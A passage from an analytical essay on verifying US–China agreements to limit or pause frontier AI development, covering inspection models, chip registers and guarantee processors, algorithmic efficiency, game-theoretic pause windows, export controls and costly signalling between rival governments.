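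In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. The first has a chance *λ* of completing a new weapon in each period. Trying costs *k*, and success would leave it better off by *G* than if it were caught and punished. A deal saves the two states an amount *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer this saving as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the weapon succeeds, because its existence then becomes known. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails but the watching state detects it, which has a probability *τ*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the cheater has no reason to try if

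[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The chance of detection has to be at least 62.5 per cent when *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, and at least 75 per cent if *G* rises to 45. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum, which they call the security requirement. Inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Suppose that in the first example inspections reach this point at a 50 per cent chance of detection. The watching state needs at least 62.5 per cent, but the inspected state can safely allow no more than 50, so no deal is possible. If a less revealing way to inspect raised the safe maximum to 70 per cent, a deal could hold anywhere between 62.5 and 70.

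The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain no more than it could have gained by arming without a deal, and both sides would save money while the deal held. In the model, a larger prize requires better monitoring but does not rule out a deal, although many people assume that a decisive prize in AI would. A very large prize would require nearly perfect monitoring, which nobody can yet provide for AI research.

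The basic model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate of them would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

They tested the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Many American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Fear of inspection thus helped to cause a false alarm, which contributed to the war of 2003.

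Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so France wanted inspections. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. In the Cold War, the United States at first proposed inspections of nearly any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible once negotiators designed inspections that revealed less.

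The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races in these three periods account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the fear of exposure may not have caused all of it. An American government determined to remove Saddam might have gone to war even after perfect inspections. Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her later book argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

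Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the conflict between transparency and security. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state had complied, provided that neither side could infiltrate it. Better sensors could replace visits by inspectors. Two open societies should also find agreement easier, because they are easier to watch without inspectors, but the United States and China are not both open. In the Cold War, the closed Soviet Union resisted the inspections that the more open United States wanted, and China has similar reasons to resist them.

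### The dead zone

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, they will see many other secrets in the process.

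Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and find four patterns.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and modern anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

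They call the last group the dead zone. A satellite that clears debris with a net, for example, closely resembles one that captures other satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

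Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors working for the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not raise concerns about secrets outside the nuclear programme, and West Germany later accepted inspection.

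Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because any sign that a system has a military purpose is likely to be deep in its code, and similar code may run in weapons, factories and banks. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail. Inspectors would probably have to see a leading model's algorithms, training data and planned uses, which no great power would willingly show a rival.

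This is a strong argument against treaties that ban military AI but allow civilian AI. It is weaker against an agreement that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, because inspectors would only have to tell a very large or advanced project from an ordinary one, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but countries would have had to do without cars and tractors. A general limit on AI would likewise deprive each country of some civilian benefits, and inspections could still expose secrets, because a large data centre may hold those of hundreds of customers.

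*Dual Use Deception* suggests limiting behaviour instead of capability. A country can see that its power grid has failed without reading anyone's code, so a ban on attacking power grids is easier to check than a ban on software that could attack them. But the victim can respond only after the damage. States may accept that for most cyberattacks, but not for a technology whose first use might be decisive.

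### Keeping military AI recognisable

In the same chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military AI easier to recognise. A small group of leading states and companies would form a cartel to set and enforce standards. They might put digital watermarks in military systems, run those systems on special hardware and isolated networks, and require them to reach decisions in ways people can follow. Auditors would check that members complied. Other countries would have to adopt the standards before they could buy advanced military AI, much as nuclear exporters demand safeguards from their customers.

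Their precedent is the separation of missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Military planners then moved missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground so they could carry heavier loads. By the 1970s the two were easy to tell apart. The planners and agencies had made these choices for their own reasons, so this distinction, which became part of the foundation for arms control, emerged without agreement. The cartel would try to create a similar distinction deliberately.

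Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide enforcement that companies could not provide alone, as customs agencies do under the Kimberley Process, a diamond certification scheme.

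A watermark identifies the military systems of states that follow the rules. A system without one might be civilian or a military system left unmarked, and an auditor would need to look inside to find out which. Vaynman and Volpe also say that for the cartel to work, a secret lead must be short, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals. These conditions fit the gradual progress that Mazarr expects, but they imply that the cartel would fail if a lead of a few months could be decisive. The cartel also would not stop a civilian company from building superintelligence.

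### Checking the machines instead of the models

Some researchers hope to escape the dead zone by inspecting the hardware and leaving the models private. Their proposals, like Plan A, start with the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international body that would keep a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from it.

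A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring their work by adding a second, smaller processor to each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. This guarantee processor would observe the chip's work and produce reports on it that outsiders could check. It might confirm that the chip had taken part in no training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data. The radiation detectors used under the INF Treaty had the same aim of checking compliance without exposing secrets. A more ambitious version of the processor would block forbidden work.

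Each country would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the device. This fear is reasonable, since many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Each could instead build its own guarantee processor, with the chip running only if both processors agreed, or build the sealed case that held the other's chips.

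Inspectors would also test finished devices in case someone had tampered with the factory. Aarne and Petrie put the chance of finding at least one compromised device at 63 per cent if inspectors closely examine one device in every thousand and a state has slipped in 1,000 compromised ones. The same formula gives about 95 per cent for 3,000 compromised devices, but less than 10 per cent for 100. Sampling therefore works well against a secret fleet large enough to train a leading model, but badly against a few stolen chips. That may be enough for a limit on training, but not to prevent the theft of a powerful model, since a single compromised device might let someone copy it.

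*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a system that relies on records instead of new hardware. AI companies would log every job their chips run, publish how they divide their computing power, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In one example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and uses more to serve customers. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The plan is designed for companies, but a government could resist an audit with far more resources than any company has.

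The auditors would also need to know which work counts as making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather restrict some harmless work than allow dangerous work. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but this would also restrict safety research and ordinary products.

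Very little of this exists as a working system between rival states.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Location and size of large data centres | The satellites exist |
| Figures that companies publish | Progress in one stage of training | OpenAI and Anthropic have published some |
| International register of chips | Who owns the chips and where they are | Proposal |
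| Audited records of computing | How much work goes into making models more capable | Proposal |
| Guarantee processors | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Proposal; some components exist |

The components include commercial security chips and open-source projects such as the OpenTitan secure chip design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that most commercial products are secure enough for this use, because their makers rush them to market and do not expect to face a hostile government. They think a basic system could be ready relatively quickly but a highly reliable one would take longer. Chips already in use would lack the new processor, so inspectors would have to track them in other ways. Checks on the models themselves are further off. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

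### When better algorithms replace chips

Counting chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them, and the number needed is falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many different tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, then estimated how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability.

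Other estimates vary widely. A 2024 paper, which covered only the first stage of training and the years up to 2023, found that the computing power needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, explained most of this result. A model that used far more computing power than it needed is easy to match with less. The reader accepted that such rapid catching up happens, but thought it a poor measure of progress in the best methods.

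Suppose that a certain dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that the chips and the training time stay the same.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 |

Inspectors could probably find 100,000 chips in one place. Finding 2,800 would be much harder, and 28 would fit in an office.

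Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had usually guessed too high, even though they could use the models and read whatever Anthropic published. An intelligence agency that similarly overestimated how much computing power a rival's models required would underestimate what a small hidden project could achieve.

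Governments could try to limit models' abilities directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their loss has fallen over time. Kaplan finds loss very useful in research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. A rival government would also have to trust the company's figures or find a way to check them.

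Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which new algorithms work. If inspectors made sure that most declared chips were serving customers, algorithms would improve more slowly, and so the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would fall more slowly. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

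Plan A's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given task kept falling sixfold each year, then after about two years and four months the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed could do work that would have taken every chip in the world at the start. The estimate can be right only if the agreement greatly slows the improvement of algorithms, or if superintelligence needs far more computing power than the whole world had when the agreement began. Even if inspectors knew where every declared chip was, they would still have to find out what researchers were learning to do with the chips.

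## How much time a cheated state has

Evidence of a breakout is useful only if the other side still has time to act on it, and that time depends on how quickly the cheater can close the gap. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this speed to work out when two governments would keep a joint pause. In his model, a leader and a follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the pause. A government that catches the other in time restarts its own development but uses no sabotage or sanctions, so the worst a cheater faces is a return to the race.

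### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader already knows. Suppose the leader halts when the gap in capability is *G*. Each month the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever remains, δ. (An earlier formula used δ for patience.) The follower draws level after

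*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In the simple formula, *u* is then about 3.9. When the leader halts, the follower is closing a sixth of the gap each month, about 13 percentage points through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that pace it would need six months, the same as its original lag, but diffusion slows as there is less left to learn. After six months nearly a third of the gap remains, and closing it takes another six.

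Both the lag and the catch-up time are estimates. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project, which judged the lead to be four to eight months, and works backwards to find what share of the follower's progress must come from learning from the leader. The share is about 80 per cent for a six-month lead, 94 per cent for four months and 58 per cent for eight. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay, puts the American lead at six to nine months, so Gan's figure is at the cautious end.

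A leader that paused alone would have about a year before the follower passed it. If it slowed down without stopping, it could stay ahead as long as its research moved at least as fast as the follower's own. Its lead would still shrink, leaving it less time to react to a sudden acceleration.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power continues to grow. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins with the same models but many more chips. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

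A fixed inspection standard would therefore fail. Suppose the treaty requires cheating to be detected within a year, which is adequate on the first day. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower has already been ahead for more than a month. The American officials who assessed START asked whether countermeasures would be ready in time. In this model, the time available for countermeasures shrinks every month, even if both sides comply.

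### What the two governments would pay for

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. These payoffs rest on assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and control over what follows is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The payoff for a mutual pause is therefore a 90 per cent chance of 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half of control), minus 0.2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so without monitoring both race.

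Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of cheating if it were going on. A cheater whose rival has a response window of *w* months escapes detection with probability e^(−*mw*). It receives 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay as long as

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

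The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with keeping the agreement. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Each government must also gain at least as much from pausing as it loses to monitoring. Pausing instead of racing raises its payoff by 1.5, and each unit of monitoring lowers it by 27, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

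| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window passes the critical value at month 18.9. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring that the pause needs.

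At the start of the agreement in this example, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, which is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued dominance more than Gan assumes, would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would require monitoring that cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what that country gains from the pause.

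### What moves the date

Several of Gan's inputs can change the result by a year or more.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
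| Leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has equal computing power and relies on its own research | Never holds |

Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last almost to its planned end at month 36. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a breakout could succeed. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day.

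Matched safety research also helps. The follower promises to do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by about a third. When he applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, the value of a mutual pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

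An agreement is harder to keep when the rivals are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind and relying on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became much cheaper. If the two are also equal in capability, a cheater moves ahead at once, and whether an agreement holds depends on how large a head start would leave the other unable to recover. No agreement holds if six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but if it takes 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4.

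The main example may understate the real follower's strength, because it assumes the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, and Freedom Frequency puts it at roughly seven to one. By Gan's square-root rule, an equally skilled follower with a ninth of the leader's chips would do its own research a third as fast, and one with a seventh, 38 per cent as fast. Gan tested followers at 27 and 42 per cent, keeping the six-month lag, and found that the pause could hold until month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. China would fall between the two, which suggests an agreement would last months instead of a year and a half. It would last longer if the lag were longer or monitoring were cheaper.

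### A race too dangerous to restart

The leader's threat to restart deters the follower only if the follower believes it. In the main example restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat is credible. If the race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, however, restarting would be worth a one-in-five chance of keeping 3, minus the development cost of 0.8, which comes to −0.2. Waiting would be worth at least 0, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead. Once the follower knows this, better inspections cannot deter it from cheating. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

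In Gan's simulations, which are based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent risk. At that level, the threat to restart becomes credible only 6.1 months into the pause, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The pause can then hold until month 10.4, but something other than the threat to restart would have to protect it for the first six months.

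If a full-speed race carried a much lower risk of catastrophe, 28 per cent, the threat would be credible from the beginning, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying for it until month 5.3.

Greater danger makes mutual restraint more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman say, but it also weakens the threat to punish a cheater by rejoining the race, because the victim would have to develop more dangerous AI itself. Plan A's arrangement for destroying chips avoids this weakness, since the victim could stop the cheater without rejoining the race, but the victim would have to be willing to risk a war.

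### What the model leaves out

Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also invented. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the parts of the model fit together and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that the cheater's research capacity keeps growing.

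Even where the pause can hold, it is also an equilibrium for both states to race. The model does not cover how two suspicious governments would come to expect restraint from each other.

Gan counts the leader as having lost once the follower passes its frozen models, but that definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years to restart, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and has to rely on its own slow research. A breakout would therefore be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to cripple the leader's data centres.

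The leader's speed after restarting should itself worry negotiators. In less than four months, it makes the progress that would have taken 18 months without a pause, because it accumulated unused computing power during the pause. Forethought warned of this danger if a deal failed, but here it arises from a pause that ends on schedule.

Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that both assumptions make agreement look too easy. But he also considers one round of decisions at a time, which makes agreement look too hard, because governments that expected to renew the pause repeatedly would have more reason to keep it.

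Gan also assumes that a cheater can secretly use its whole research programme, and that its computing power keeps growing as fast as before. Plan A would control the supply of new chips, so a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if the cheater's capacity for research stopped growing, but it might not be much longer to begin with. The follower in the main example does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and learns the rest from the leader. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, which could support a project of about that size, and better algorithms would then have the same effect as more chips.

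### Losing the ability to restrain AI

While Gan asks how long governments could keep an agreement, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how long they will still be able to make one. Scher and colleagues proposed limiting AI training and research and keeping large groups of chips in monitored data centres. Starting from that proposal, Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of adopting it and judges how reversible each would be.

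The developments he thinks governments could reverse are mostly political. States that refuse inspections may change their minds, AI companies may lose influence, and governments may become more willing to enforce rules. Chips that have spread too widely would be difficult to bring back under control. He considers five developments almost impossible to undo: better algorithms, entirely new methods, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help. A government that waits for relations with its rival to improve may therefore no longer have the technical means of restraint by the time they do.

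Much of Barnett's argument depends on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch even small groups of chips. Even if the model's owner deleted it, the owner could not prove to a rival that it had kept no copy. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

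Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful one. The pause in Gan's example begins when AI can already automate the engineering of AI systems, and Plan A allows development to continue to about the level of the best human experts. By Barnett's standard, both would stop development after restraint had become much harder. Plan A's designers accept this risk because the systems could help with safety research, but the pause works only if nobody has copied the models elsewhere.

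Barnett says nobody can know in advance when the window will close, because researchers cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. He therefore advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few countries, paying for research on monitoring devices and exchanging information with rivals. He expects this to cost relatively little and points out that none of it stops AI development. The advice is persuasive if progress is fast or unpredictable. A government that shares Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress would see less need to hurry, although it might still want to track chips.

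### Treaty dates and forecasts

Plan A has the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. In November 2026, four months after Plan A was published, the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Plan A pauses AI at about that level, but not until 2035. If these forecasts are right, a treaty signed in 2029 would probably come after the models it was meant to regulate.

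Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI may be responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. Several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated, also give dates of 2027 or the middle of 2028.

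This relies heavily on one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Yet even if they are too pessimistic by a year, a treaty in 2029 may well come too late. The AI Futures Project chose that year because a scenario needs dates, and wrote in July that it wanted something like the plan soon because it did not know how much time remained.

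The United States could slow its own companies first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation. They add that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced research to steal. Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capabilities work that might gain a year, and they want governments to use that year to put Plan A or something similar in place. A year's delay from 2027 would still end before 2029. By Gan's figures, a leader that stopped completely on its own would also have about a year before the follower passed it, so negotiators would have roughly a year under either a cap or a complete stop.

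Theft could leave a cheated state much less time. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained such a researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. China would then need days or weeks to catch up instead of a year, and the two countries would be like Gan's equal rivals, for whom an agreement is hardest to sustain.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

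American export controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, gives the threshold as a processing capacity of 12 million on the government's scale, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies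 based in the United States.

The rule should slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This interval differs from catch-up time, however. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.5, because it learns most of what it needs from the leader. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months.

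Chinese companies may respond by relying more on diffusion. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a growing use of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, and says this could undercut the chip controls. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, and argue that distillation deserves attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. Nobody has measured the split, and Gan's figure of about 80 per cent for diffusion follows from his assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time. If the true share is much smaller, chip controls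 would do more to lengthen the window.

A weaker China would also be less willing to agree to a pause, which could cancel this benefit. It would expect a smaller share of control after a race, and Gan's mutual pause preserves whatever share each country would have had, so the pause would be worth less to China and a breakout would be more tempting. If China expects 45 per cent of control instead of half, the critical window rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months. That two-month increase is larger than the month and a half gained by cutting China's research by a quarter. Gan's model does not connect the two effects, and the figures are too uncertain to say which would be larger in practice.

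Beijing might also want a deal more if it restored China's access to chips. The United States could offer that access, but doing so would reduce the time it has to respond to a breakout. The reduction would depend on how it provided access. Barnett recommends that governments sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer remote access instead, because this keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that are easy to track. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is easier for the United States to count, and to switch off after a breakout, than one inside China. Licensing monitored remote access would therefore reduce the response time less than selling China the same chips.

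## First steps when trust is low

A government that would rather hold back than race has to convince its rival of this by doing something that a government planning to race would refuse to do. A promise is not enough, because a government planning to race would promise the same thing.

### Signals that separate the two types

Kydd calls such an act a costly signal. As noted earlier, it also has to be small enough to risk.

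A gesture that requires a large sacrifice does not necessarily show that a state is benign. In the earlier examples, both a benign and a hostile state get 2 from a mutual race. If a gesture persuades the rival to hold back, a benign state holds back too and gets 4, while a hostile state races alone and gets 5. The hostile state therefore gains 3 from being trusted and the benign state only 2, so the hostile state would be willing to sacrifice more to make the gesture.

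| | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being trusted | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of a publicity campaign for peace | 1 | 1 |
| Net result of the campaign | +1 | +2 |
| Cost of scrapping weapons for surprise attack | 1 | 4 |
| Net result of scrapping them | +1 | −1 |

Both a benign state and a hostile one would run the campaign, so the rival learns nothing from it. Raising its cost to 2.5 would make it a sign of hostility, since only the hostile state would still run it. Scrapping the weapons does help the rival tell the two apart, because a hostile state's plans depend on them and a benign state has little use for them. Suppose the rival starts with 50 per cent trust, and hostile states scrap such weapons one time in four, perhaps because they have others hidden. Seeing the weapons scrapped should raise the rival's trust to 80 per cent.

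The state making the gesture also has to estimate how likely the rival is to respond. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, the expected gain is 0.8 for a benign state and 1.2 for a hostile one. The loss from the gesture must therefore be less than 0.8 for a benign state and more than 1.2 for a hostile one. At a 10 per cent chance, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.3. So when suspicion is deep, the first step has to be smaller, but it is still possible if the state can find a step that hurts a hostile government considerably more than a benign one.

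In AI, opening a data centre to a rival's monitors might be such a step, since it would harm a government most if that government was planning a breakout there. But monitors may also learn other secrets, as Coe and Vaynman warn, and that would harm benign governments too.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a plan for such gestures during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed that one superpower announce its intention to reduce tension and then take a series of small steps, on a published schedule, that the other side could easily check. It would invite the other side to respond, but would carry out each announced step regardless and continue the series for some time without a response. It would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, take larger risks only as the rival responded, and resist firmly if the rival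 tried to exploit a concession.

Two governments that play tit for tat can get stuck, because each keeps answering the other's last hostile move. Osgood's plan lets either government break this cycle by starting with small conciliatory steps that the other can match. But a patient hostile state can match several small steps to set up a large betrayal, so matching reveals little about a state's intentions until the steps get larger.

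By Gan's figures, the United States could stop AI development alone for about a year before China passed it, so a one-month pause would risk little. But the pause might not reassure China, because a government bent on dominance could also stop for a month at little risk, and China could not easily confirm that American researchers had stopped work.

### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

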